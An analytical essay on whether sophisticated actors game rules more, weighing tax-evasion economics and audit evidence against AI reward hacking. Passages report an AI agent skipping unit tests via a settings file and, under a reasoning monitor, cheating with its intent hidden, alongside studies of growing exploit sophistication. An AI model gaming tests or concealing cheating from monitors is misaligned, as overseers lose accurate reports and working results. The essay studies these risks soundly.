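# Do More Sophisticated People Game Rules More, and What Would It Show About AI?

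## The argument from human gaming and what it has to show

Gaming means improving one's result on a metric, or under a rule, without serving the purpose behind it. A metric is a measurable stand-in for something people care about. Taxable income stands in for ability to pay, a capital ratio for a bank's capacity to survive losses, and an exam mark for what a student knows. No metric exactly matches what it stands in for, and people often complain that wealthy taxpayers, large banks and well-coached students benefit most from the mismatch. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry that if the most sophisticated people game the most, AI systems will game more as they grow more capable, and people will find it harder to notice.

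A tax shelter and a piece of computer code illustrate the similarity between human and AI gaming on which the argument rests. For years large American technology companies cut their tax bills with a scheme nicknamed the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich". In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) explains that a company assigned its intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries, and a combination of Irish and Dutch firms then shifted the profits to places with little or no tax. The scheme used the tax laws of three countries in a way that nobody who wrote them had intended.

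The code comes from a training run at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. An AI agent had to make a partly written program pass all its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of a program. The agent left a missing component unwritten and added a few lines to a settings file so that the testing software would skip all the tests, since a skipped test cannot fail. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reproduces the reasoning the agent wrote beforehand, which begins "To skip all tests".

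AI researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system games the score that people use to train or test it. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries things, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A single trick, such as a chain of subsidiaries or a skipped test, is called an exploit. Exploits don't require great intelligence. In one of Schneier's examples, a simple system learning to stack blocks was rewarded for the height of one block's bottom face, so it learned to flip the block upside down. A hobbyist trained a robot vacuum to avoid triggering its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back.

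Exploits can be legal or illegal. Tax evasion is the illegal failure to report or pay tax owed. Tax avoidance, such as the Double Irish, uses legal arrangements to lower tax, often against the purpose of the law. Schneier reserves the word "hack" for legal exploits, which follow the rules but subvert their intent, yet the example he keeps returning to was illegal. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to recognize an emissions test and run the pollution controls only during it, so on the road the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The distinction between legal and illegal exploits matters when weighing evidence, because someone with good legal ways to cut a tax bill has less reason to hide income, and a study that counts only evasion will make that person look honest.

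### Who has drawn the comparison

According to the scaling argument, stronger optimizers find more and subtler exploits. An optimizer is anything that searches for ways to raise a metric, such as a person, a firm with its advisers, or a training process that adjusts a neural network.

Schneier has argued for a version of this since 2020, when his essay *Hacking the Tax Code* treated tax law as a kind of program that takes in a year's financial information and puts out the amount owed. In this comparison, loopholes are software vulnerabilities, avoidance strategies are exploits, and tax attorneys and accountants are the hackers who examine every line. He expected that a machine-learning system given the whole tax code and told to minimize tax would find many new hacks, subtler than the human ones and harder to discover, because the rules are the only constraint on such a system and nobody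 can state its goals completely.

That inference does not depend on claims about rich people. Schneier argues in *A Hacker's Mind* (2023) that the wealthy hack most effectively because they can devote more resources to the search, buy expertise, make more use of a hack once they have it, and influence the officials who decide whether it stays legal. Only the first two advantages concern the ability to find exploits. The third concerns what the actor stands to gain, and the fourth concerns power.

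He also thinks that AI systems differ from people. In the 2021 essay he wrote that reputation, fear of punishment and lack of time hold human hackers back, and that AI systems will not have the same limits. In Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* he called them "a different animal". Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, adapted from his August keynote at the DEF CON hacker conference, describes the difference as one of kind and predicts that AI hacking will happen more often as systems get better at solving problems on their own. This may be true, but it weakens an argument from human behaviour, because the more AI systems differ from people, the less anyone can learn about them by studying people.

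OpenAI's comparison is shorter. After a summary, its post notes that humans often find and exploit loopholes, and gives the examples of sharing subscription accounts, claiming subsidies meant for others, reading regulations in unforeseen ways, and lying about a birthday to get free cake. Almost anyone could do most of these, and some are fraud. OpenAI then infers that "Since even humans (who by definition have human-level intelligence) reward hack systems", more intelligence alone probably will not solve the problem. This is a claim that the problem will persist, and it implies nothing about whether cleverer humans game more than others. OpenAI discusses growth only in the next step, where it argues that greater capability "may exacerbate the problem" by equipping agents to find more complex exploits that are harder to monitor. It bases this on its own models, which it had found increasingly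 adept at exploiting flaws in their tasks, and not on people.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) has a closer parallel to the tax shelter. To show how reward hacking could arise, it describes a corporation whose reward is profit and whose large team of lawyers looks for loopholes. The example can help readers understand reward hacking without supporting any forecast about what happens as systems get stronger.

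### Four claims that can come apart

"Stronger optimizers game more" can mean that they game in a larger share of their attempts, that they know more exploits (whether or not they use them), that they use exploits that are harder for other people to detect, or that their gaming does more harm. Someone can know more exploits and still game less often. For example, a locksmith knows more ways through a door than most burglars do but breaks into fewer houses.

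OpenAI's experiments show that cheating can become both rarer and harder to detect. A second AI model read the agent's written reasoning and flagged plans to cheat, and in one experiment each flag lowered the agent's reward. The agent then cheated less often than an agent without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the reasoning no longer mentioned it. In this experiment the monitor saw only the reasoning and not the actions, which made hiding easier. Anyone relying on the monitor's count would have concluded that cheating had nearly stopped. This error is called detection bias. A measurement that catches crude exploits but misses subtle ones will show gaming falling when it has only changed form.

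The same separation helps reconcile reports about AI that seem to conflict. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes "increasingly sophisticated" exploits. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how far coding models' scores on visible tests exceed their scores on hidden ones, and reports that this reward-hacking gap is smaller for stronger models, though never zero. Both can be right, because exploits can become more sophisticated while the gap shrinks.

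The harm from gaming depends on the system being gamed as much as on the attacker. In the May 2026 article *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier points out that software companies can fix a flaw in days, whereas a country generally takes years to amend its tax code, while lobbyists press legislators to keep the loophole. By that reasoning, the same AI system could do more damage to tax revenue than to software, even if it gamed both equally often and equally cleverly.

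### The premises

The argument needs four premises to get from wealthy taxpayers to AI systems. In these premises, "sophistication" means the ability to find and carry out exploits, using either one's own skill or hired expertise.

1. More sophisticated people game more.
2. They do so because they are more sophisticated.
3. The mechanism also operates in AI training.
4. Nothing that grows with capability offsets it.

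The first premise is empirical, and it would be false if more able or better-advised people gamed the same rule no more than others did. The scaling argument combines four claims, so the premise could fail for one and hold for another. For example, sophisticated taxpayers might hide income no more often than anyone else but still use schemes that auditors rarely recognize. A finding that skilled people game less may reflect detection bias, since they may conceal it better. But if defenders of the premise treat every low count as a sign of better concealment, no evidence could count against it.

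The second premise is about cause. Wealth buys good advisers, but it also raises the amount at stake. Suppose a tax scheme costs $50,000 in legal fees and saves 2 per cent of income. It breaks even at an income of $2.5 million. Someone on $100,000 would save $2,000 and lose $48,000 overall, however well they understood tax law. Because the fee is fixed, it can produce a steep difference in tax avoidance between rich and poor people who are equally skilled. If the difference disappeared once researchers compared people with equal stakes and equal access, the first premise would still hold but the second would not. For AI, this would suggest that gaming depends much more on how strongly training rewards an exploit than on how capable the system is.

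The same point came up in the comments on Schneier's *New Book*, the 2022 blog post that announced *A Hacker's Mind*. One reader wrote that an accountant whose loophole survives an audit has merely understood the rules better than the officials who wrote them. Schneier agreed, and said the same of hackers and programmers. Another reader had already objected that lobbyists often plant the loophole, so the accountant who uses it needs no more insight than a novice running somebody else's hacking tool. Schneier's 2021 essay concedes that lobbyists do this constantly, though he classes it as hacking the legislature rather than the tax code. To the extent that rich people's loopholes come from lobbying, their gaming is poor evidence about skill in finding exploits.

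With the third premise, the argument moves from people to machines and becomes an argument by analogy, which infers that two things that share some features probably share another. Such an argument is strong when the shared features cause the further one, but surface likeness counts for little. A whale is shaped roughly like a shark, but it would be wrong to infer from this that it has gills, because the shape suits swimming and is weak evidence of ancestry. The shared name "code" is likewise only a surface likeness between tax law and software.

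Incompleteness is a better candidate. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield observed that contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, and that designers unavoidably misspecify reward functions, the rules that assign an AI system its score. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues trained language models on simulated regulations. They call regulations "structurally similar to reward functions" because both set measurable thresholds and leave part of the intent unstated.

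Incomplete rules are a real shared cause of gaming, but they don't explain enough for the scaling argument. A clumsy taxpayer and a brilliant one face the same incomplete law, so incompleteness alone cannot explain why the brilliant one would game it more. The scaling argument needs a second shared cause to explain that. The most likely one is search, because whoever considers more courses of action will find more that satisfy the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose.

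People and training processes search in different ways, however. A taxpayer notices a loophole, weighs the saving against the risk, and decides. In reinforcement learning, an exploit can spread because it scored well, even if nothing in the system made a decision. OpenAI's agent found two exploits that affected nearly all its training environments, and each time the rate of hacking rose sharply until staff fixed the bugs. Enforcement differs too. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a group that used language models to find previously unrecorded loopholes in German law, and the group notes that courts absorb most exploits through interpretation. A judge can consider what a statute was for, whereas an automatic test rewards an exploit immediately. OpenAI's models often wrote "Let's hack" before hacking, which seems to weaken Schneier's distinction that "humans know when they're hacking".

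Evidence that exploits in AI depend on the design of the reward, and little on capability, would count against the third premise, but it is hard to collect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns that comparing reward-hacking rates across models does not separate the effect of scale from those of training, prompting, architecture and choice of tasks. Researchers who compare rich and poor taxpayers have similar difficulty separating the effects of skill and stakes.

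The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook because the human pattern provides no evidence about it. A wider search turns up more exploits but also more honest solutions, and an agent that can write the missing component has less to gain from skipping the tests. Capability may also bring a better grasp of what people meant. In Schneier's example, a person asked to fetch coffee doesn't buy a plantation, because people fill the gaps in a request from context and shared norms. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes grounding AI systems in similar norms and institutions. A system might know many more exploits than its predecessor but use fewer of them if its grasp of intent improved as fast as its search and training gave it reason to act on that grasp.

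Better tools for defenders are another possible offset. Mozilla used Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and has fixed them. Schneier expects software defenders to have the advantage in the long run. He is more pessimistic about tax, citing the carried-interest loophole, which successive American administrations have tried to close but legislators have left open for decades. A legislature with the same model could find loopholes in its tax law just as quickly, but would still have to vote to close them.

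## What decides whether someone games a rule

Someone who knows of an exploit may still leave it alone. Her choice depends on what the exploit would save her, what it costs to set up, how likely the authorities are to catch her, and how much cheating bothers her. In symbols, she gains from using it if

s·B − F(k) − q·P − m > 0

Here B is the amount at stake, such as her income, and s is the share of it that the exploit saves. F(k) is the cost of finding and running the exploit for someone with skill k. q is the chance of detection, P is the penalty, and m is the moral or reputational cost, expressed in money. Even if the result is positive, she will still prefer the honest route if it leaves her better off.

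Suppose a tax scheme saves 20 per cent of income, and leave detection and conscience aside for the moment.

| Income | Cost of the scheme | Tax saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | −$30,000 |
| $10 million | $50,000 | $2 million | $1.95 million |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The people in the top two rows are equally skilled, but only the richer one would gain from the scheme. The person in the bottom row is no richer than the one in the top row, but she would gain too, because she knows enough tax law to set the scheme up for $10,000. The scheme breaks even at an income of $250,000 if it costs $50,000, and at an income of $50,000 if it costs $10,000.

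The gap between rich and poor in this example comes from the adviser's flat fee. If the adviser charged a quarter of the tax saved instead, someone on $100,000 would pay $5,000 and keep $15,000, and the scheme would save people money at every income.

Penalties usually do less than fixed costs to separate rich from poor, because they tend to grow with the amount hidden. If the authorities catch the scheme one time in ten and take back the saving plus half as much again, the expected penalty is $3,000 for the skilled person on $100,000 and $300,000 for the person on $10 million. The scheme still pays for both. Conscience can separate them if it weighs equally on each. If each would give up $8,000 to avoid feeling like a cheat, the scheme no longer pays for the person on $100,000, who stood to gain only $7,000, but it still pays easily for the person on $10 million. Two equally scrupulous people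 can therefore behave differently because one has more to gain, unless scruples grow with the sums involved.

### Two routes to the same pattern

Schneier lists several advantages that wealthy people have as hackers, and these affect different terms of this formula. Their resources and hired experts lower F, their larger fortunes raise B, and their influence over officials lowers q or P. Each of these changes makes rich people game more, so observing that they do doesn't show which one is responsible.

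In two imaginary countries, everyone earning more than $250,000 uses the 20 per cent scheme and nobody earning less does. In the flat-fee country, the scheme costs everyone $50,000. In the know-how country, people earning more than $250,000 happen to understand tax law and can run the scheme for $10,000, while everyone else would need $60,000. A researcher who had only incomes and tax returns could not tell the two countries apart. She would have to find people whose income had changed but whose knowledge had not. Someone whose income fell from $10 million to $100,000 would drop the scheme in the flat-fee country but keep it in the know-how country. Studies that measure skill directly try to make the same distinction.

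A person's own skill hardly matters when she can hire an expert. If a law firm sells the scheme to anyone for $50,000, every client has the same F, even if she doesn't understand the scheme, and whether she buys it depends mostly on her stakes.

If a training run rewards a weak AI model and a strong one equally for passing a test, B is the same for both, and only a difference in know-how could make the strong one game more. Even then, the strong model's skill at passing honestly could cancel the effect.

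For example, two salespeople might each be offered a $10,000 bonus for hitting a target. Faking the orders would cost either of them $1,000 in trouble and $4,000 in expected penalties, leaving $5,000. The better salesperson counts the effort of hitting the target honestly as a $3,000 cost, which leaves her $7,000, so she sells honestly. The weaker one counts that effort as an $8,000 cost, which would leave only $2,000, and so fakes the orders. Even if the better one could fake them with no trouble, she would clear only $6,000 and would still prefer to sell. Greater skill increases gaming only when it lowers the cost of the exploit by more than it lowers the cost of honest work.

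### Tax evasion as a gamble

Economists had a model of cheating on taxes long before anyone applied the idea to AI. The starting point for most of their work is Allingham and Sandmo (1972), who in *Income tax evasion* treated evasion as a bet. The taxpayer knows her true income and chooses how much of it to hide. If the authorities miss the hidden part, she keeps the tax on it. If they find it, she pays the tax and a penalty. She picks the amount that gives her the highest expected utility, meaning the average of how well off she would be in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. With the penalty set as a multiple of the tax she evaded, as Yitzhaki proposed in 1974, she maximizes

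(1 − q)·u((1 − t)Y + tE) + q·u((1 − t)Y − θtE)

where Y is her true income, E the part she hides, t the tax rate and θ the size of the penalty relative to the tax evaded. The function u turns money into well-being. It rises more slowly as she gets richer, which makes her averse to risk.

Suppose the tax rate is 50 per cent, the penalty equals the tax evaded and is added to the tax owed, and the authorities examine every return and find hidden income 40 per cent of the time. That is far more often than any real tax office could manage, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. If u is a logarithm, losing a tenth of her spending money hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. Someone on $100,000 does best by hiding $20,000. She has $60,000 to spend if the authorities miss it and $40,000 if they find it, an average of $52,000, compared with a certain $50,000 if she is honest. Hiding more would raise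 the average, but the added risk would outweigh the gain.

A person on $10 million would also hide 20 per cent, or $2 million. With these preferences, the share hidden is the same at every income. It rises with income only if people take proportionally bigger risks as they get richer, and falls if they take proportionally smaller ones. The standard model therefore does not by itself predict that rich people evade a larger share than anyone else.

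It also has trouble explaining why some people evade nothing. In the example, evasion is a favourable bet whenever the chance of detection is below one half, and a taxpayer who cares only about money will always take at least a little of a favourable bet. One reason some people don't is that employers and banks report a lot of income to the tax authority, so hiding that income is nearly futile. Another may be the taxpayer's preferences. Sandmo's later review, *An Evasive Topic*, covers alternative accounts of what taxpayers want, with particular attention to why someone evades at all. The term m in the adoption formula represents such preferences crudely, by letting someone turn down a favourable bet.

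### Paying for a lower chance of detection

In Allingham and Sandmo's model, a taxpayer cannot change her chance of being caught. Real taxpayers can, and *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) lets its taxpayer pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely, for instance by moving income offshore or running it through a complicated network of private businesses. The paper added this option partly to explain why random audits of American taxpayers had found so little hidden income among people with the very highest incomes.

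In the earlier example, a $50,000 arrangement might cut the auditors' success rate from 40 to 10 per cent. The fee would take everything the person on $100,000 has left after tax. For the person on $10 million, it would be 0.5 per cent of her income, and the better odds would lead her to hide about 79 per cent of that income instead of 20. The arrangement becomes worth buying at an income of about $340,000, or about $68,000 if skill or a cheaper adviser cuts the cost to $10,000.

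Guyton and colleagues prove the general result by splitting the effect of concealment on a taxpayer's well-being into the loss from paying the fee and the gain from the better odds. As her income grows, the fee becomes a trivial share of it and the loss shrinks towards zero. The gain does not shrink as long as she still wants to hide a meaningful share of her income, so at some point it exceeds the loss. Every taxpayer in this model is equally capable, and income alone determines who conceals.

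The proviso could fail for someone who wanted to hide the same number of dollars at any income, or who was completely deterred by harsh penalties, because they might never find the fee worth paying. Guyton and colleagues think this is unrealistic, since the authorities rarely impose harsh penalties and many people at the top do conceal income. Their second reason assumes part of what the model is supposed to explain, so the model is better read as a possible explanation of the pattern than as separate evidence for it.

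Their proof also allows for concealment at lower incomes, because it establishes only that everyone above some income will conceal. A plumber paid in cash, for example, needs no lawyer to hide the income, so F is close to zero. Economists generally believe that the self-employed at all incomes hide cash earnings.

More auditing can lead more people to conceal income. If the authorities in the example found unconcealed income only 20 per cent of the time, the $50,000 arrangement would become worthwhile at an income of about $620,000. If they double that rate to 40 per cent but get no better at finding concealed income, the threshold falls to $340,000. Everyone between those two incomes then has a reason to switch to the arrangement. A similar shift occurred in OpenAI's experiment with a monitor that penalized written plans to cheat.

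The example also leads to detection bias without further assumptions. Auditors find the $20,000 hidden by the person earning $100,000 in 40 per cent of cases, so they detect 8 per cent of that person's income on average. They find the $7.9 million hidden by the person earning $10 million in 10 per cent of cases, which also averages about 8 per cent of income. A study based on audit results would make the two look equally honest, although the richer one hides about four times as large a share of income.

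The same model covers legal avoidance if we reinterpret q and the fixed cost. A taxpayer who takes a doubtful but arguable position does not need to hide it. For her, q is the chance that she is audited multiplied by the chance that she then loses the legal argument, and the fixed cost goes toward strengthening that argument.

### What a score reveals as stakes rise

Anyone who relies on a metric also has to worry about how much it still reveals once people have responded to it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) assumes that people differ in both their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them by it, and their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can push the result above that level. An observer sees only the final result, which mixes the two.

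In the simplest version of the model, each further point costs more than the last, and a person stops when the next point costs as much as it is worth to her. Her score is then

score = natural score + w × gaming ability

where w is the strength of the incentive. It rises with the stakes and with how easily people can manipulate the score.

With nothing at stake, one student, Ruth, would score 70 and another, Peter, would score 60, but Ruth's gaming ability is 1 and Peter's is 5. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in scores across a whole population that comes from natural scores. In that population, natural scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points, gaming ability has a standard deviation of 5, and the two are unrelated.

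| Incentive w | Ruth | Peter | Share from natural scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 | 100% |
| 1 | 71 | 65 | 80% |
| 2 | 72 | 70 | 50% |
| 3 | 73 | 75 | 31% |
| 4 | 74 | 80 | 20% |

At an incentive of 3, Peter overtakes Ruth, although neither student has changed in any way that the exam was designed to measure. When w is 1, an examiner who sees a score 10 points above average should attribute 8 of those points to the natural score. When w is 4, she should attribute only 2, because high scorers are then mostly people who are good at raising scores. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that as stakes rise, a score gives more information about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

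Gaming distorts a ranking because people differ in their ability to game. If everyone had a gaming ability of 5, all scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can also stay the same when the people with the highest natural scores find it easiest to add points.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a companion paper, Frankel and Kartik (2019) describe "gaming ability" as responsiveness to incentives, so the name is misleading if it suggests cleverness. This responsiveness depends on how burdensome manipulation is for a person and how willing she is to do it. Their 2020 slides for that paper add her private gain from a better result. Gaming ability therefore combines into one number most of what the adoption formula separates into F, B and m. The model explains why a metric gets worse as more depends on it, but it can't be used to tell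 whether Peter gains on Ruth because he is cleverer, wants the place more, or has fewer scruples.

The companion paper also covers how much weight a decision maker should give the score. Suppose a bank at first takes credit scores at face value, with a weight of 1. Borrowers open and close accounts to improve their scores, so the scores predict less. The bank lowers the weight, borrowers adjust again, and the process might settle at 0.7, the weight that best fits the data borrowers produce in response to it. Frankel and Kartik prove that the bank would make more accurate decisions with an even lower weight, say 0.6, because borrowers would manipulate their scores less. The scores would then be informative enough to justify a weight of about 0.75, but the bank would have to keep it at 0.6. In a competitive market, a single bank couldn't do this, because rivals that used the data fully would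 take its best customers.

All of this assumes that effort spent raising a score is worthless in itself. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2023) tested this assumption on the ENEM, a Brazilian school exam that federal universities began to use for admissions at different times between 2009 and 2017. Similar students therefore took the same exam with different stakes. When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public school students grew by about 10 per cent, as one would expect if better-off students prepared more. But the scores also became better predictors of who would stay at university and graduate, with correlations 10 to 30 per cent higher. Private school students had improved across a wide range of skills, particularly those that predicted later success.

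In Frankel and Kartik's model, a student's natural score is what they would get with nothing at stake, so extra study counts as gaming. Studying more would not count if gaming meant raising a score without serving the exam's purpose. Rich students who pull further ahead on a high-stakes exam may be exploiting it or may have learned more, and an examiner cannot tell which from scores alone.

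## Tax evasion and avoidance from the middle to the top of the distribution

Tax auditors can check the figures people report, which examiners usually can't do. Random audits should therefore show how much income people at each income level leave out. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax authority, has a programme of random audits, and at first sight its results suggest that the richest Americans are the most honest.

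Guyton and colleagues pooled the programme's audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. They have revised their paper several times since 2021, and the December 2025 figures replace the earlier ones. The audits covered 105,167 taxpayers, including 12,003 from the top 1 per cent of reported incomes. Taxpayers had left out 4 per cent of their true income overall, and between 4 and 5 per cent through most of the distribution. The rate fell steeply within the top 0.1 per cent, and in the top 0.01 per cent auditors found only 0.6 per cent missing. These figures include honest mistakes as well as fraud, because auditors' corrections do not distinguish between the two.

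Someone who hides most of a large income looks poor when ranked by reported income, so the researchers ranked people by their income after auditors had corrected it. The bottom tenth by reported income accounted for 21 per cent of all under-reporting, compared with only 1.4 per cent for the bottom tenth by corrected income. Most of the unreported income belonged to people much higher up.

### What the random audits missed

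The low rate at the top is odd because the very rich have far more income on which the IRS gets only partial information, such as capital gains and partnership profits. The IRS estimates that people leave out 17 per cent of this income, but only about 1 per cent of wages and pensions, which employers and pension funds report to it and withhold tax from. Wages and pensions make up about 90 per cent of income in the bottom 99 per cent, so one would expect under-reporting to rise at the top.

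The IRS also audits people it suspects, and between 2007 and 2013 it audited about 17 per cent of the top 0.01 per cent each year. Those auditors recommended an extra $967 million a year in tax from the group. Even if everyone they didn't audit had paid in full, the group would have failed to pay at least 1.2 per cent of what it owed, whereas the random audits imply less than 0.05 per cent. Guyton and colleagues concede that this difference alone may not be statistically significant. But if the suspicion-based audits caught half of the group's evasion, the true amount would be twice what they found, and the random-audit estimate is precise enough to rule out a figure that high. Half is a generous assumption, since those audits reached only 17 per cent of the group.

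Foreign bank accounts provide a more direct test. In 2008 the American authorities began forcing foreign banks to hand over records, and many people then reported accounts for the first time. Among those who first did so between 2009 and 2011 were 187 people who had already been through a random audit. Auditors had flagged fewer than 5 of them, but until tax year 2009 auditors were not specifically checking for foreign accounts. A fairer test uses the 41 people with accounts in tax havens whose audits came after the checks began. Auditors missed at least 37 of them. They also missed at least 94 of 98 people who later entered the IRS's disclosure programme for offshore accounts.

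These samples are small, and they somewhat exaggerate auditors' failure to find hidden accounts, because anyone an auditor caught would have stopped hiding the account and never reached the list. The researchers therefore made a comparison that avoids this problem. Nearly 7 per cent of people in the top 0.01 per cent appear on their lists of likely offshore evaders, which cover only some of the people who hid money abroad. Random audits found undeclared accounts among a far smaller share of high earners.

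People hid more income through private businesses than through offshore accounts. Partnerships and S corporations, a common type of American private company, are called pass-through businesses because they pay no corporate income tax and their owners pay tax on the profits instead. People in the bottom 90 per cent of the income distribution get less than 5 per cent of their income this way, compared with as much as 45 per cent at the very top. When auditors examined randomly selected owners, they rarely checked the business's own books. They found that owners left out 4.6 per cent of pass-through income, compared with 36.7 per cent for sole proprietors, whose businesses they examined fully. When the IRS audited 4,515 S corporations directly for 2003 and 2004, it found that they had failed to report 19.5 per cent of their net income, mostly by inflating deductions.

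The S corporation audits also found that large companies generally failed to report about 15 per cent of their income, but those with owners in the top 0.1 per cent failed to report only about 5 per cent. This appears to contradict the view that the rich evade more. Either these owners are more honest, or the auditors, who used routine procedures, could not follow the affairs of a big company with many branches.

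Guyton and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing two schemes that the IRS has singled out. In a micro-captive scheme, a business owner pays insurance premiums to an offshore company she also owns, deducts the premiums at home, and pays no tax on them abroad. In a syndicated conservation easement, investors join a partnership that owns land, give up the right to develop it, and deduct an inflated value for that right as a charitable gift. In 2018 these investors claimed deductions averaging 4.9 times what they had invested. Participation in both schemes rises sharply with income even within the top 1 per cent, and the rich users of micro-captives are almost all owners of large S corporations, who had looked very honest in the audits. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because people can join more schemes without hiding a larger share of their income.

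### Correcting the totals

To correct the totals, the researchers had to make assumptions. In their main estimate of offshore income, they start from $1,058 billion of American wealth in tax havens in 2007, assume that owners hid 95 per cent of it from the IRS, and apply a taxable return of 6 per cent. This gives about $60 billion of hidden income, most of it belonging to the top 0.1 per cent. For pass-through businesses, they assume that owners did not report 20 per cent of business income and smaller shares of investment income. They also vary these figures to produce a cautious and an aggressive estimate.

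| Estimate | Top 1%'s share of all under-reported income | Share of the top 1%'s own income that it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits alone | 11.4% | 2.3% |
| Cautious correction | 20.7% | 5.6% |
| Main correction | 33.0% | 9.2% |
| Aggressive correction | 44.2% | 14.9% |

The corrections add between 9 and 33 percentage points to the top 1 per cent's share of under-reporting. This group receives roughly 20 per cent of all income, so it would account for roughly 20 per cent of under-reporting if it were as honest as everyone else. The random audits put its share at about half that. The cautious version of the corrections raises the share to about 20 per cent, and the other two put it higher, which would make the group less honest than other people.

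The main version of the estimate also assumes that business owners at every income level hide the same share of their business profits. If the top 1 per cent is still estimated to hide more, this is because more of its income comes from private businesses and offshore accounts, where it is easy to hide. A middle-income employee who was just as willing to evade tax and knew tax law just as well could not hide her salary. The estimate is therefore evidence more about the opportunity to hide income than about skill at hiding it.

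### Leaks and amnesties in other countries

Leaked bank records let researchers study tax evasion without relying only on audits. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), Alstadsaeter, Johannesen and Zucman combined leaks from offshore financial institutions with data from tax amnesties and random audits, and matched the names to wealth records in Scandinavia. They estimate that people evade 3 per cent of personal taxes on average, but that the richest 0.01 per cent by wealth evade 25 to 30 per cent. In leaked records from HSBC's Swiss arm, this group held 52 per cent of the Scandinavian customers' money.

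A leak is valuable because it includes customers who would never have confessed and whom no auditor would have caught. But it covers only the institutions whose records got out, and the estimate depends on how well their customers represent everyone who hid money abroad. The Scandinavian figures are also not directly comparable to the American ones, because they are for missing tax by wealth rank instead of missing income by income rank. Alstadsaeter and colleagues show that a model of the supply of evasion services could explain the steep rise in evasion with wealth, so the pattern may depend on which customers banks choose to serve.

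Elsewhere in Europe, a study of a Dutch tax amnesty found that hidden wealth had only a modest effect on top wealth shares, and Baselgia's work on Switzerland found that evasion was spread more evenly across the distribution.

The Dutch result is compatible with heavy evasion at the top. Suppose a group owns 5 per cent of a country's declared wealth and has hidden a further tenth of that amount. Even if nobody else has hidden anything, counting the hidden money raises the group's share only to about 5.5 per cent. The Swiss result is harder to reconcile with heavy evasion at the top. Amnesties reveal only people who choose to come forward, and the richest evaders, who have the best advice, may not. But evasion may also be less concentrated in some countries, as the fixed-cost model would predict wherever hiding money is cheap.

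### Income that no auditor found

The most thorough IRS auditors find about three times as much under-reporting as the average one, so the IRS estimates how much would turn up if every auditor were as good as the best. This method, detection-controlled estimation, raises estimated under-reporting in the United States from about 4 per cent of true income to about 11 per cent. Most of the estimated total is therefore income that nobody has traced to a particular person, and researchers have to decide how to divide it between rich and poor.

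The best-known attempt to measure how tax noncompliance varies with income is Johns and Slemrod's *The Distribution of Income Tax Noncompliance* (2010), which used audits for 2001. It found that the share of true income that people misreport generally rises with income and peaks between the 99.0 and 99.5 percentiles. The share of tax owed that people fail to pay, however, is highest among those with lower incomes.

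Low earners can escape a larger share of their tax than high earners even when both hide the same share of their income. Suppose the first $15,000 of income is tax-free and a single rate applies above that. Someone earning $20,000 who hides a tenth of it removes $2,000 of her $5,000 of taxable income and escapes 40 per cent of her tax. Someone earning $1 million who hides a tenth escapes only about 10 per cent. Whether the poor or the rich evade more can therefore depend on whether a researcher measures the share of income hidden or the share of tax escaped.

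Johns and Slemrod multiplied the under-reporting that auditors had found for each person by a fixed factor, about 3.4 for most of the missing income. When Guyton and his co-authors used the same method in their 2021 draft, the economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter objected that it inflates the figure for people at the top. An auditor who found a very large sum was probably one of the thorough ones, so multiplying her findings by more than three gives too high a total.

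Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, imagined that a tenth of auditors find everything and the rest find a fifth. Auditors would then find 28 per cent of evasion on average, so the right factor for scaling up detected evasion across the whole population would be about 3.6. Suppose each of ten people has hidden $100,000. Nine meet ordinary auditors, who find $20,000 each, and the method estimates that each of the nine hid about $71,000. The tenth meets a thorough auditor, who finds all $100,000, and the method estimates that she hid about $357,000. The total is correct at $1 million, but the method places nine people too low in the income ranking and one too high. The net effect on the top 1 per cent could be positive or negative.

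Reck and colleagues also tried Auten and Splinter's alternative, in which the factor falls from 8 for people with little detected under-reporting to 1 for those with the most. This lowered the estimate for the top 1 per cent. Reck and colleagues accepted that the fixed factor might overstate evasion at the very top, if one ignores what even the best auditors miss. Auten and Splinter did not dispute that random audits miss offshore accounts and much business income, so the two sides disagree only about the amounts.

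Estimates of the top 1 per cent's share of under-reporting still differ widely. Splinter put it at 16 per cent in a letter published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), compared with 27 per cent in Johns and Slemrod. Guyton and colleagues get between 22 and 39 per cent after adding undetected income of every kind. In *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, Iselin and Reck (2024) trace the low figure to an assumption that the two thirds of under-reporting missed by random audits is distributed like the third they detect. That assumption is hard to accept because the audits didn't examine most of the books of businesses that rich people own.

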